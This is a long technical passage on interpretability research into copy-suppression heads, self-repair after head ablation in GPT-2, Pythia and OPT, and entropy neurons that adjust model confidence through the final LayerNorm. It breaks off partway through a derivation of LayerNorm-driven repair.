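Induction heads continue repeated sequences. If a text contains token A followed by token B and A appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises its logit. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and others also reported heads that attend to the earlier B and lower its logit. McDougall and colleagues call this behavior anti-induction and suspected that it was copy suppression. Once an induction head has written a prediction of B into the residual stream, a copy-suppression head would attend to the earlier B and lower its logit, without needing to detect the repeated sequence.

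Heads from GPT-2, Pythia and several other model families were scored on two tasks. One score measures how much a head lowers the prediction of the correct name on IOI prompts, and the other measures how much it lowers the prediction of the correct next token in repeated sequences of random tokens. The scores are strongly correlated among heads that suppress on both tasks, and L10H7 ranks highest on both. Random sequences contain no names or grammar, so a head that suppressed only names in sentences could not produce this pattern.

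The researchers also replaced the IOI score with one from OpenWebText, measured where the model's most likely token had already appeared in the text. No head suppressed tokens in one setting and promoted them in the other, but some suppressed them in only one. The correlation across heads is therefore imperfect, and it doesn't establish that induction heads upstream set off the suppression. But it suggests that researchers who had seen L10H7 only on IOI, or only on repeated sequences, would have described its function too narrowly.

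### Copy-suppression heads in other models

GPT-2 medium, the next size up, appears to have at least two such heads. In the 2023 version of their paper, McDougall and colleagues ran the attention test on every head in that model, and the two that stood out most were among its three most negative heads on IOI. They also found weaker cases in Pythia, which was trained without dropout and uses separate matrices for embedding and unembedding, so copy suppression does not depend on dropout or a shared matrix.

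Copy-suppression heads become weaker as models grow. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in a Pythia model with more than 6 billion parameters and in Meta's Llama-2. The clearest cases in Llama-2 are L26H28 in the 7-billion-parameter model and L30H24 in the 13-billion-parameter model. The direct effects in Llama-2 are much smaller than in GPT-2 small, perhaps because models with more heads spread the behavior across them. On IOI prompts, the Llama-2 heads do not separate into positive and negative groups. McDougall and colleagues did not work out the mechanism in any of these larger models.

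Gupta and colleagues combined the two weight tests into a single score, which makes it easier to compare models of different sizes. On a random sample of 2,048 tokens, they counted how often a token was among the five that the head lowers most when it attends to that token, and how often a predicted token was among the five that the head attends to most. A head's score is the smaller of the two fractions. Pythia-410M has one head that scores at least 0.5, Pythia-12B has two, and none of the four sizes in between has more than two.

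These scores depend only on rank order, so a head can score well and still have little effect. To compare strength, Gupta and colleagues took the two highest-scoring heads in each Pythia model and measured how much they normally suppress the correct name on IOI. The suppression is about 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M, or 25% of the logit difference, but only 0.2 logits, or 5%, in Pythia-12B. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, the heads they identified suppress the name by 0.41 logits, or about 9%.

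A copy-suppression head can help a model by lowering a wrong answer. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced IOI circuits in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and found copy-suppression heads that help with the task. On their account, the stream entering these heads already predicts both names strongly, and the heads lower the name that has appeared more often, which in IOI is the wrong answer. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, also found heads that lower the repeated name in the fully trained Pythia-160M, 410M and 1B.

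The teams selected heads in different ways, which may explain why these findings seem to conflict with the standing suppression that Gupta and colleagues measured. Dahiya and Blondin looked for the head that contributes most to lowering the repeated name, while Gupta and colleagues chose heads by their weights, without regard to which name they lower. Pythia-410M probably contains heads of both kinds. Both would fit the rule, which applies to any token that the model predicts and the text already contains.

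Whether a head can contribute to self-repair depends on which name it suppresses. If it lowers the logit of the wrong name, weaker suppression after an ablation reduces the logit difference further.

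## How much self-repair copy suppression explains in GPT-2 and Pythia

On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in GPT-2 small to its two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10. Gupta and colleagues later measured release, the weakening of suppression after an ablation, in GPT-2 XL and six sizes of Pythia. They found that it accounts for between none and about two-thirds of the repair.

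### The 39% result

The measure behind the 39% compares each later component's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after the ablation of the name movers. If component *i* contributed *x*ᵢ in the intact model and *y*ᵢ after the ablation, its share of the self-repair is

(*y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ (*y*ⱼ − *x*ⱼ)

The sum covers the components downstream of the name movers, and the plot of the results shows both attention heads and MLP layers among them. The sum has no separate term for the final LayerNorm. Both negative heads have a negative *x* and a higher *y*.

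This is a share of the net change, in which falls offset rises. If the two heads' contributions together rose by 0.78 logits, other components' rose by 1.42, and the rest fell by 0.20, the two heads would account for 39% of the net change but 35% of the total rise.

The paper is also not entirely clear about which heads the experiment removed. Its text describes ablating all three name movers, but the plot's caption mentions only those in layer 9. If head 10.0 stayed intact, it could have contributed to the repair and changed every other component's share of it.

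The 39% may include a small amount of new support for the answer as well as weaker suppression. In the ablation by Wang and colleagues, L10H7 ended up slightly supporting the answer, and the same may have happened here.

### Do the negative heads follow the name movers?

McDougall and colleagues tested whether the loss of the copied name caused the change in the negative heads. They left the name movers in place and changed only what the negative heads received from them, replacing it with the name movers' output on prompts with three unrelated names. The name movers still wrote the correct name to the output, but the negative heads could no longer read it from them.

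In the intact model, the negative heads attend more to the correct name than to the repeated one. With the replaced input, this attention gap averaged only 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10, where each head's attention weights sum to 1. A head that attends equally to both names lowers their logits by similar amounts, so it has little effect on the logit difference, though it may still lower the correct name's logit. The smaller attention gap therefore explains release in the logit difference better than it would explain release in a single logit.

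The weights support the same conclusion. For each of 141 names, the researchers calculated what a name mover would write if it copied that name. They then used a later head's query-key matrix to rank all 141 names by the attention they would receive. For both negative heads and every name mover upstream of them, the copied name had a median rank of 1. McDougall and colleagues conclude that the name movers entirely control the negative heads on this task, and that the 39% is almost all copy suppression. The attention experiment supports this conclusion for the choice between the two names, which is what the logit difference measures.

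### How L11H10 backs up L10H7

Self-repair also occurs between the two negative heads. L10H7 comes first and suppresses a token that earlier layers predict, which leaves L11H10 with less to suppress. If a researcher ablates L10H7, the prediction stays strong in the residual stream, and L11H10 compensates by suppressing it more.

On ordinary text, this interaction accounts for up to half of the small rise in loss that McDougall and colleagues measured when they removed L10H7's output from the inputs of all later components. Their explanation is that L11H10 lowered a token's logit a second time because its input no longer reflected that L10H7 had already lowered it. They were surprised that restoring L10H7's output to L11H10's input alone hardly changed the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions.

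This interaction probably reduces the release on IOI. When the name movers are removed, L10H7 suppresses the correct name less, so the remaining prediction of that name reaches L11H10 at closer to full strength. L11H10 then has more to suppress than it would if L10H7's suppression had stayed the same. It makes more sense to assign the 39% to the pair than to split it between the heads.

### What copy suppression leaves unexplained

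The remaining 61% comes from components that normally do little to suppress the answer. When the name movers predict a name, the backup heads attend to it less and the negative heads attend to it more. Attention from the backup heads raises the name's logit, while attention from the negative heads lowers it. Ablating the name movers reverses both effects on attention, so the backup heads add more to the correct name's logit and the negative heads subtract less. Both changes increase the logit difference.

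The calculation with 141 names shows this opposition in the weights. If a name mover's copying had no effect on a later head, the copied name's median rank would be near 71. For backup heads 10.2, 10.10 and 11.2 it lies between 136 and 141, so these heads tend to avoid a name that an earlier head has copied. The pattern is weaker for 10.1, with ranks of 86 and 128 for the two layer-9 name movers. Head 11.6, which Wang and colleagues did not count among the eight backup heads, also shows the pattern, with ranks above 130 for all three name movers.

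Negative heads respond partly to the predicted token's unembedding direction, but most backup heads do not seem to depend on it. When McDougall and colleagues removed the correct name's unembedding direction from the later heads' query inputs, most backup heads contributed about as much as before. Adding more of name mover 9.9's whole output made backup heads attend less to the correct name, but adding only the part along the name's unembedding direction did not.

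Most of what controls the backup heads is therefore in other parts of the name movers' output, which nobody has identified. The calibration argument applies to components that respond to how strongly the model predicts a token. Backup heads seem largely insensitive to the most direct sign of that strength, so applying the argument to them would require further evidence.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* estimates how much the backup heads compensate for the loss of the three name movers. Zero-ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits, and this increase was larger when more of the name movers were ablated. Holding the eight heads at their outputs from the intact model lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

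That fall is about half of the 1.11 logits that the backup heads had added, so other components must have made up for some of the difference when the backup heads could not respond. The negative head L11H10 is a natural candidate, because it comes after most of the backup heads and would have had less of the correct name to suppress. The experiment did not test this, but it does offer some independent support for the role of L10H7, which repeatedly appeared among the eight heads whose direct contribution rose most.

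Copy suppression may not help in the same way in other models, even closely related ones. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a negative head in GPT-2 medium, 19.1, that suppresses the repeated name instead of the correct one, so the damage would increase if the head stopped suppressing it. The heads that direct its attention are also mostly different from those that direct the model's other mover heads.

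McDougall and colleagues also mention a head in Stanford's retrained GPT-2 small that pushed less against the correct name after an ablation, as a copy-suppression head would. But in the intact model, this head attended equally to the correct name and to the second mention of the repeated name, so it does not select its target as L10H7 does. A negative contribution that shrinks after an ablation is therefore not enough to identify copy suppression.

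### An exact account of the damage

The 39% describes changes in later components, but it leaves open how those changes add up to the loss at the output. Gupta and colleagues use a decomposition that covers the whole change in the logit difference. Call the logit difference *m*, and let *a*ᵢ be the direct contribution of component *i*. They always divide by the final LayerNorm scale of the intact run, even when they measure contributions in the damaged run. Every head and MLP layer belongs to one of three groups: the targeted heads *T*, the copy-suppression heads *CS*, and all others *O*. In either run,

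*m* = Σ_T *a*ᵢ + Σ_CS *a*ᵢ + Σ_O *a*ᵢ + *n*

where *n* is whatever the sum of contributions misses. Subtracting the intact run from the damaged run gives one change for each term:

- The targeted heads lose *D* logits of direct contribution, which is the deficit.
- The copy-suppression heads change by *R*, the release.
- All other heads and MLP layers change by *B*, the net backup response.
- The last term changes by *N*, because the damaged model divides by a different LayerNorm scale.

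The logit difference therefore changes by −*D* + *R* + *B* + *N*. The harm *H* is the amount by which it falls, so

*H* = *D* − *R* − *B* − *N*

Total repair is *D* − *H*, which equals *R* + *B* + *N*. If nothing responded to the damage, *R*, *B* and *N* would all be zero and the whole deficit would reach the output. Any of the three can also be negative and add to the harm.

This equation holds by definition, apart from small numerical errors. It shows where the contributions changed but not why. The "backup response" *B* includes more than any heads that begin to do an ablated head's job. It also includes MLP layers and surviving retrieval heads, even those that increased the damage from the ablation.

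Gupta and colleagues target what they call retrieval heads, which differ somewhat from the name movers in GPT-2 small. They select these heads by their attention. A head scores points if it attends most to the correct name when the model is about to predict it, or if it attends from the second mention of the repeated name to the first. From the heads that pass a threshold, they exclude those that suppress copies and rank the rest by direct contribution. They then set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero at every position in the prompt.

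### GPT-2 XL and the comparison with 39%

When the ten highest-ranked retrieval heads are removed from GPT-2 XL, total repair is 0.97 logits. Release accounts for 0.32 of this (33%) and the backup response for 0.51 (53%), which leaves about 0.14 (14%) for normalization. The percentages are calculated from the logit figures.

Removing ten heads already releases 78% of the 0.41 logits of standing suppression in this model, so release can't grow much further. The backup response has no such limit, and from twenty removed heads onward it is at least twice as large as the release. Normalization never contributes more than 0.21 logits, and beyond about 140 removed heads it slightly increases the harm. In the largest ablations, the model still favors the correct name on average, but it would favor the wrong one without these responses.

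The formula for GPT-2 small has no separate term for normalization. If we also leave normalization out for GPT-2 XL, release accounts for 0.32 of 0.83 logits of repair, or 39% again. The match is a coincidence, because the share depends on how much damage the researcher does, especially when one source of repair runs out before the others. If the experiment had stopped at twenty heads instead of ten, the same calculation would give at most a third.

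The two experiments differ in other ways that affect the share. McDougall and colleagues chose two negative heads known to lower the correct name on IOI, so both had suppression to release. Gupta and colleagues selected heads by their weights, so a head that suppresses the answer but scores poorly on the weight tests would count towards the backup response. The denominators also differ, since the earlier one covers only components downstream of the name movers. Both experiments found that release is a substantial part of the repair, but they don't show that the percentage is the same in small and large GPT-2 models.

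### Release in small and large Pythia models

For Pythia, Gupta and colleagues interpolated between ablations of different sizes to estimate release at the shared deficit of 0.5 logits. After release, about 27% of the deficit remains in Pythia-410M and nearly 90% in Pythia-12B.

Release is therefore about 0.37 logits in Pythia-410M and a little over 0.05 in Pythia-12B. Total repair is about 0.55 and 0.12 logits respectively, so release accounts for roughly two-thirds of repair in the smaller model and somewhat over 40% in the larger one. These shares are calculated from rounded figures, and the second is especially rough because both release and total repair are small in Pythia-12B. Release also accounts for about 0.31 of the 0.43-logit difference in repair between the two models, or nearly three-quarters.

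The larger model seems to release less suppression mainly because it has less to lose, about 0.2 logits against 1.1 in the smaller model. The fractions released at this deficit are closer, about a third in the smaller model and a quarter in the larger. Gupta and colleagues suspect that smaller models need more suppression because their middle layers favor the answer too strongly.

The sizes in between do not follow a smooth decline. Gupta and colleagues chose the heads and the ablation strength on other prompts, then repeated the comparison on 2,000 new ones, with larger deficits of around 0.8 logits. All numbers in the table are in logits except the last column, which is calculated from the others.

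| Pythia model | Deficit | Release | Backup response | Normalization | Total repair | Release as share of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | 0.864 | 67% |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | 1.021 | −4% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | 0.783 | 0% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.412 | 41% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.268 | 40% |
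| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.270 | 28% |

The three smallest models repair more than the whole deficit, but only Pythia-410M does so mainly through release. In the 1B and 1.4B models, release is close to zero and the backup response accounts for nearly all the repair. In Pythia-1B, a single head accounts for at least 90% of the positive response among attention heads outside the targeted and copy-suppression groups. Repair drops sharply between 1.4B and 2.8B. Release is higher in the 2.8B model, so the drop must come from a weaker backup response.

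Release therefore explains much of the difference between the smallest and largest models, but not the decline across the whole range. The comparison also includes only one trained model of each size. The reported error bars measure variation between prompts, so they cannot show whether another Pythia-1B, trained from a different random initialization, would also have almost no release.

### How release grows with the damage

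In Pythia-410M, the copy-suppression heads release about 73% of the deficit at both 0.5 and 0.8 logits. In Pythia-12B, they release about 10% at the smaller deficit and 9% at the larger one. Release therefore grows roughly in proportion to the damage over this range, as it would if the heads suppressed the answer less as the signal weakened. A threshold that switched suppression off all at once would not produce this pattern, at least not on average over many prompts.

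When Gupta and colleagues removed the first ten retrieval heads of Pythia-410M one by one, suppression fell almost to zero by the tenth. Suppression had about 1.1 logits to release and offset 73% of the deficit, so it would run out at a deficit of roughly 1.5 logits. Any repair of damage beyond that has to come from other mechanisms.

Suppression falls by more than it would if it were simply proportional to the signal. The intact model's logit difference is 4.31, and it would be about 5.4 without the copy-suppression heads' direct contribution. These heads therefore cancel about 20% of what the rest of the model supplies. If they always cancelled 20%, suppression would fall by only 20% of a deficit, rather than the observed 73%. This suggests that the heads respond mainly to the retrieval heads, which supply only part of the answer's advantage. Suppression could also begin only above a certain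 signal strength and then rise steeply. The averages are compatible with either explanation.

### Testing the causes

The accounting can't show whether a response is directly to the missing heads or to something else that changed. Gupta and colleagues therefore used path cuts across the Pythia models. These cuts remove the retrieval heads' output from the input of selected later heads but leave it in place for every other component.

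The copy-suppression heads suppressed the answer less when they lost direct input from the retrieval heads. This agrees with GPT-2 small, where replacing the input from the name movers removed the negative heads' preference for the correct name. The selected backup heads contributed more after a full ablation but about the same or slightly less after the path cut. Removing the retrieval heads' direct input is therefore not enough to activate the backup heads, which probably respond to wider changes in the model's computation.

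This is hard to reconcile with the weight analysis of GPT-2 small, in which a name mover's output directly reduced several backup heads' attention to the copied name. The two models may work differently, but the methods also differ. The weight analysis shows what effect a signal could have by itself, while cutting a path measures the effect of removing that signal when all the other inputs remain.

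Gupta and colleagues also tested what happens when the heads cannot respond to the damage. After damaging the retrieval heads, they held selected backup heads at their intact outputs at the answer position, then held the copy-suppression heads too. In Pythia-410M, the damage normally leaves the logit difference 0.07 above its original value. With the backup heads held, it is 0.08 below, and with both groups held, it is 0.73 below. That is close to the full deficit of 0.80, so the responses of the two groups together account for most of the repair.

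In Pythia-1B, the copy-suppression heads show no release in the accounting, yet holding them fixed along with the backup head lowers the logit difference by 0.94 logits more than holding the backup head alone. A plausible explanation is that the backup head normally restores the answer so completely that the copy-suppression heads have as much to suppress as before. With the backup head held fixed, the answer's signal would stay weak and the copy-suppression heads would suppress it less. The published figures do not include the release when only the backup head is held, so this remains a conjecture.

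In all six models, the extra harm from holding the copy-suppression heads fixed is greater than their measured release. The extra harm is 0.65 logits and the release 0.58 in Pythia-410M, compared with 0.14 and 0.08 in Pythia-12B. The extra harm isn't a better estimate of release under normal conditions, because it includes effects on later components and was measured while the selected backup heads couldn't respond. But it shows that a head can have a small share of the repair because another component responded first.

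When both groups are held fixed, the harm in the three largest models exceeds the original deficit. In Pythia-2.8B it reaches 1.77 logits, about twice the 0.89 that the retrieval heads had contributed. The components that could still respond must therefore have increased the harm on balance.

### Does the pattern hold in other models and under compression?

Meta's OPT models, from 2022, show a similar decline in release as model size increases. Gupta and colleagues compared four sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters at a deficit of 0.5 logits. The fraction of the deficit left after release increased with each larger model. In the largest, it slightly exceeded 100%, so the copy-suppression heads suppressed the answer slightly more after the ablation than before. Larger ablations still produced substantial repair in that model, so other parts of the network must have been responsible.

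Deleting a head's entire output is an artificial kind of damage. Quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory, leaves a head working but less accurate. Gupta and colleagues quantized the attention weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit integers and left the copy-suppression heads unchanged. The ten heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54, so the rest of the model made up for 1.16 logits, or 68% of the loss.

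The researchers deliberately used a poor quantization method, with a range of values three times wider than necessary on one side, to cause visible damage. The result shows that models can compensate for heads that are still active, but it doesn't predict how well a carefully compressed model would perform. The published text also doesn't divide the 1.16 logits between release and other sources.

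To compare model sizes, they chose the rounding steps more carefully and quantized enough heads to bring each model's deficit as close as possible to 0.5 logits. The fraction of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, though not steadily. In OPT it rose from 41% in the smallest model to 98% in the largest. The 1.4B and 2.8B Pythia models never reached a deficit of 0.5 logits at this precision, so the damage was not fully matched across models.

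The amount of self-repair also depends on the kind of damage. Pythia-410M repaired only about 45% of the deficit under careful quantization, compared with about 110% of a similar deficit under ablation. This may be because a quantized head still sends later heads some of the other information that controls their attention, even when it writes less of the correct name. The copy-suppression heads would then keep suppressing the name more than its weaker signal warrants. Nobody has tested this explanation.

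Gupta and colleagues also pruned half of all attention heads, always keeping the copy-suppression heads. They searched up to 200,000 random selections for ones that removed many of the ten most important retrieval heads. Average repair under these selections was positive at every model size but smaller in larger models. With ordinary random selections, it varied around zero with no steady trend. Pruning this many heads can also remove some that would have compensated, so the remaining repair depends on which of those are left.

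## Entropy neurons and the final LayerNorm

While copy-suppression heads lower the logits of particular tokens, entropy neurons reduce the model's confidence in whatever it is predicting. They do so by increasing the scale by which the final LayerNorm divides the residual stream. This shrinks all the logits in the same proportion, which spreads the probabilities more evenly but hardly changes the order of the tokens. If an ablation makes an entropy neuron less active, the remaining logits grow, which counts as self-repair. The final LayerNorm can also cause some self-repair when no later component responds, and the usual way of measuring its contribution combines this effect with that of the entropy neurons.

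Entropy neurons are named after the entropy of the model's output, −Σ *p*ₜ ln *p*ₜ, which measures how widely the model spreads probability across tokens. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

### Large weights that barely affect the logits

In 2023, Shahar Katz and Yonatan Belinkov found last-layer neurons in GPT-2 with unusually large output weights but little effect on the logits, and guessed that these neurons add a constant to the residual stream. Wes Gurnee and others independently found the same neurons and named them entropy neurons, after showing that artificially increasing their activations changes the entropy more than increasing those of other neurons. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how entropy neurons change the entropy and when they are active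 on ordinary text.

The large weights suggest that these neurons are useful, even if they seem to have no effect on the logits. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty that shrinks any weight that doesn't lower the loss enough to justify its size.

To find such neurons, Stolfo and colleagues used a measure called LogitVar. Each neuron adds a fixed vector *v*, multiplied by its activation, to the stream. If *w*ₜ is again the unembedding row of token *t*,

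LogitVar = Varₜ [ *w*ₜ · *v* / (‖*w*ₜ‖ ‖*v*‖) ]

The term in brackets is the cosine similarity between the neuron's vector and the token's row, and LogitVar is the variance of this similarity across the whole vocabulary. A neuron that promotes some tokens over others has a high LogitVar. A neuron with a LogitVar close to zero moves all the logits by about the same amount, and the softmax cancels any shift that all tokens share. Because the formula divides by the length of *v*, even a neuron with very large weights can have a low LogitVar. The researchers selected six neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small that combine large weights with a very low LogitVar.

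A large vector can have so little effect because the unembedding nearly ignores some directions in the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, the unembedding turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, so it could use every direction. A singular value decomposition finds 768 perpendicular directions and gives each one a singular value, the size of the change in the logits when a component writes one unit along that direction (before division by the LayerNorm scale). The values drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th direction. Stolfo and colleagues call the last dozen directions the unembedding's effective null space.

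Entropy neurons write almost entirely into this space. If *V*₀ contains the bottom *k* directions, the fraction of a neuron's length that lies within them is

ρ = ‖*V*₀ᵀ *v*‖ / ‖*v*‖

In GPT-2 small, where *k* = 12, a vector in a random direction would have a ρ of about 0.125, and one entirely inside the null space would have a ρ of 1.

These directions still affect the logits through the final LayerNorm, which divides the stream by a scale that depends on its total size. If the rest of the stream has size *q* and the neuron writes a vector of size *a* at right angles to it, the scale is proportional to √(*q*² + *a*²). A larger *a* leaves every product *w*ₜ · *r* nearly unchanged but increases the scale that divides it, so all the logits shrink. If the neuron's vector instead partly cancels something already in the null space, the stream gets smaller and the model becomes more confident.

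### The test with a frozen scale

To test whether entropy neurons work through the scale, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron's activation to its average and measured the absolute change in the loss. They did this once with the LayerNorm scale recomputed, which gives the neuron's total effect, and once with the scale held at its value in the intact model. The second measurement leaves only what the neuron does by favoring some tokens over others. The fraction of the effect that depends on the scale is

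1 − (effect with the scale held) / (total effect)

On 25,600 tokens of C4, a large collection of web text, the two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They differed greatly for the six entropy neurons, some of which lost most of their effect when the scale was held fixed. Across the last layer, the neurons with the highest ρ also depended most on the scale. A similar experiment in Llama-2 7B found neurons that change the entropy considerably but rarely change the most likely token.

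The mechanism is weaker in some model families. The scale accounts for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, Llama-2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B. Many measurements of self-repair come from Pythia, where entropy neurons should contribute less to it through the scale than they do in GPT-2.

Dropout may explain part of the difference. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout. The version with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the ten or so smallest, so its effective null space was more pronounced. They suggest that this makes entropy neurons more common, although Pythia's standard models, trained without dropout, also contain some.

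### How other studies select the neurons

Later studies have used different criteria to identify entropy neurons, so they may not all describe the same kind of neuron. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) searched the last layers of five models with up to 8 billion parameters. They chose neurons with a low LogitVar and a high ρ, which selected at most two neurons per thousand in each model. They did not require large weights, because in Llama-3-8B the neurons that met the other two criteria had smaller weights than the rest of the layer. For GPT-2 small, they treated 40 directions, instead of 12, as the null space.

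In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether entropy neurons explain why a model's confidence changes in post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In versions of Llama and Mistral models from before and after post-training, they took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights and selected the ten with the lowest LogitVar. The lists from before and after overlapped heavily, and the shared neurons had a similar balance of weight size and LogitVar in both versions. They conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence.

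This conclusion is stronger than a comparison of weights can support, because an entropy neuron's effect also depends on its activation, which comes from earlier layers. If post-training changed those layers, the neuron could be much more or less active even with the same output weights. Their main models also included Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model in which Tighidet and colleagues found that a filter for large weights would miss likely entropy neurons. Still, the result suggests that post-training leaves the neurons' output weights mostly intact.

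### Entropy neurons on repeated text

Repeated text is easy to predict, so a model has good reason to be confident about it, but sometimes it becomes overconfident. Stolfo and colleagues took 100-token passages from C4 and repeated each one, so that GPT-2 small could predict most of the second copy from the first. Loss and entropy both fell in the second copy. The average activation of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially, and entropy neurons changed more than almost any other neurons in the last layer.

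The researchers then clipped each neuron during the second copy, resetting its activation to its first-copy average whenever it rose above that average. Clipping neuron 11.2378 lowered the entropy by up to 70%, so this neuron normally keeps the model from becoming much more confident. Clipping 11.584 or 11.2123 slightly raised the entropy, so these two neurons seem to increase confidence on repeated text. A neuron that cancelled part of what was already in the null space would have this effect.

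Entropy can fall by 70% with only a small change in the predictions. If only two tokens are possible and one leads by 5 logits, its probability is 99.3%. Increasing both logits by 30% widens the lead to 6.5 and raises the probability to 99.8%, but cuts the entropy by 72%. On predictable text the entropy is already low, so a moderate increase in the logits' scale can remove most of it.

As expected of a component that restrains overconfidence, neuron 11.2378 also slightly raises the loss on tokens that the model predicts correctly and prevents some very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one passage from C4, GPT-2 small confidently but wrongly predicts "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity limits the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama-2 7B, 31.3228, follows the same pattern.

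The effect is smaller on natural text. The researchers collected 1,000 passages from C4 in which a six-token phrase occurs twice. Clipping 11.2378 on these repeats lowered the entropy by up to 20%. Another neuron, 11.2870, is active mainly on the first few tokens of a repeat, where it also raises the entropy. Higher entropy makes sense there because a text that mentions "Mr. Smith" may later mention a different "Mr.", in which case copying the earlier name would be a mistake.

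Tighidet and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons restrain copying when the text contradicts what the model has learned. Their prompts state a falsehood and then begin to repeat it, for example "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can copy "Italy", answer "France" from memory or say something else. When they set each entropy neuron to its average activation, 2.0% to 6.2% of the "something else" answers changed to copies in four of the models, compared with less than 1% for random sets of neurons of the same size. Mistral-7B did not show this change, but 2.2% of its answers from memory changed to copies, compared with 0.6% for random neurons.

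These are percentages of small groups of answers. Over all prompts, the ablation changed the source of only 0.1% to 1.0% of the answers. The mechanism predicts a small number, because the researchers always took the most likely token as the answer, and multiplying all the logits by the same factor would not change which token is most likely. The few switches must come from what the neurons write outside the null space, or from the constant terms in the logits, which the LayerNorm scale does not affect.

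### Disabling the induction heads

An entropy neuron can contribute to self-repair only if its activation changes when an earlier component fails. Stolfo and colleagues tested this on repeated text by disabling three induction heads of GPT-2 small (L5H1, L5H5 and L6H9). They forced each head to attend only to the first token of the sequence, where heads often attend when inactive. This is gentler than deleting a head's output because it puts the head into a state that occurs on ordinary text.

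Disabling L5H1 lowered the average activation of neuron 11.2378 from about 9 to about 4. Disabling either of the other two heads alone made little difference, but disabling all three brought the neuron close to its activation on the first, unrepeated copy. Disabling comparable heads in layers 5 and 6 that do not perform induction had little effect. Disabling the heads that make the model confident on repeated text therefore makes the neuron that restrains this confidence less active. Release requires this drop in activity, but the experiment did not measure the resulting change in the logits.

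Three other entropy neurons, 11.584, 11.2123 and 11.2910, also became less active without L5H1. For 11.584 and 11.2123, this probably adds to the damage on repeated text, since clipping them made the model less confident. Neuron 11.2870 became less active on the first few tokens of the repeat but more active afterwards, so it would offset some of the damage at first and add to it later. The effect of an ablation on confidence depends on the sum of these responses, so it can't be inferred from a single neuron.

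Most of the signal that reaches 11.2378 seems to indicate only that the text is repeating, not which token to copy. In a second experiment, Stolfo and colleagues replaced L5H1's output with its average over many repeated passages, which removed information about particular tokens but kept what the head writes whenever text repeats. The neuron's activation fell only from about 9 to about 8. But adding the same average to the first copy of a passage had little effect, so the neuron probably also depends on some other sign of repetition.

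The induction heads also affect the entropy neurons indirectly. For most of these neurons, the heads' direct contribution to the activation is small or has the wrong sign. On repeated text, much of the direct input comes from head L11H8 and the MLPs in layers 8 to 10, which presumably pass on the induction heads' signal.

The type of ablation should therefore matter a lot. Disabling L5H1 completely would remove much of the neuron's restraint, while mean ablation over similar texts would remove very little, even though both stop the head from copying the right token. The mean ablation that Wang and colleagues used on the indirect object identification (IOI) task also preserved what similar prompts have in common. If entropy neurons respond there to the general fact that a name has appeared before, their activations would hardly have changed when the ablation removed the particular name from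 the name movers' output.

### How much a weaker entropy neuron can restore

An example with made-up numbers shows how such a fall in activation affects the logits. Suppose the final stream has size 100, and an entropy neuron contributes a vector of size 30 at right angles to the rest. The rest then has size √(100² − 30²) ≈ 95.4. The correct token's logit is 12, and a researcher ablates a head that contributes 1 to it. If nothing else changed, the logit would fall to 11.

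But suppose the entropy neuron relies on a signal from that head, and its vector shrinks from 30 to 10. If we ignore the ablated head's own effect on the size of the stream, the new size is √(95.4² + 10²) ≈ 95.9. All remaining logits grow by a factor of 100/95.9 ≈ 1.043, so the correct token's logit rises from 11 to about 11.47. The ablation therefore lowers the logit by 0.53 instead of 1, and the self-repair is 0.47. If the vector had shrunk in the same proportion as neuron 11.2378's activation, which fell from 9 to 4, the self-repair would be about 0.42.

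The neuron's standing suppression in this example is 0.58 logits, because the logit in the intact model would be 12.58 without the neuron. Most of this suppression is released. The squared lengths of perpendicular vectors add, so a vector a third as long increases the stream's length by only about a ninth as much. A moderate fall in activation can therefore release much of the suppression.

The change in scale repairs much less of the damage when we measure the correct token's lead over another token instead of its logit. Suppose the strongest rival has a logit of 9, which the ablated head did not affect. The correct token led by 3 before the ablation and would lead by 2 afterwards if the scale stayed the same. Rescaling raises both logits, so the lead grows only from 2 to about 2.09. The change in scale therefore restores 47% of the loss in the correct logit but only about 9% of the loss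 in the logit difference.

An entropy neuron cannot replace the information the ablated head supplied, because it only multiplies what remains. If the head had supplied the correct token's whole lead, no lead would remain to multiply. If ablation put the correct token behind its rival, weaker suppression would widen the gap. This helps explain why normalization was a minor term in Gupta and colleagues' IOI experiments.

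### Repair when no component responds

The scale can also shrink simply because the ablated head's output is missing. Rushing and Nanda derive this effect for a head in the last layer of a model like Pythia, where only the final LayerNorm comes after the head. Let *S* be the scale before the ablation and *S*′ the scale after it, and leave out the constant term. The logit changes by

Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) · logit + (*S*/*S*′) · ΔDE

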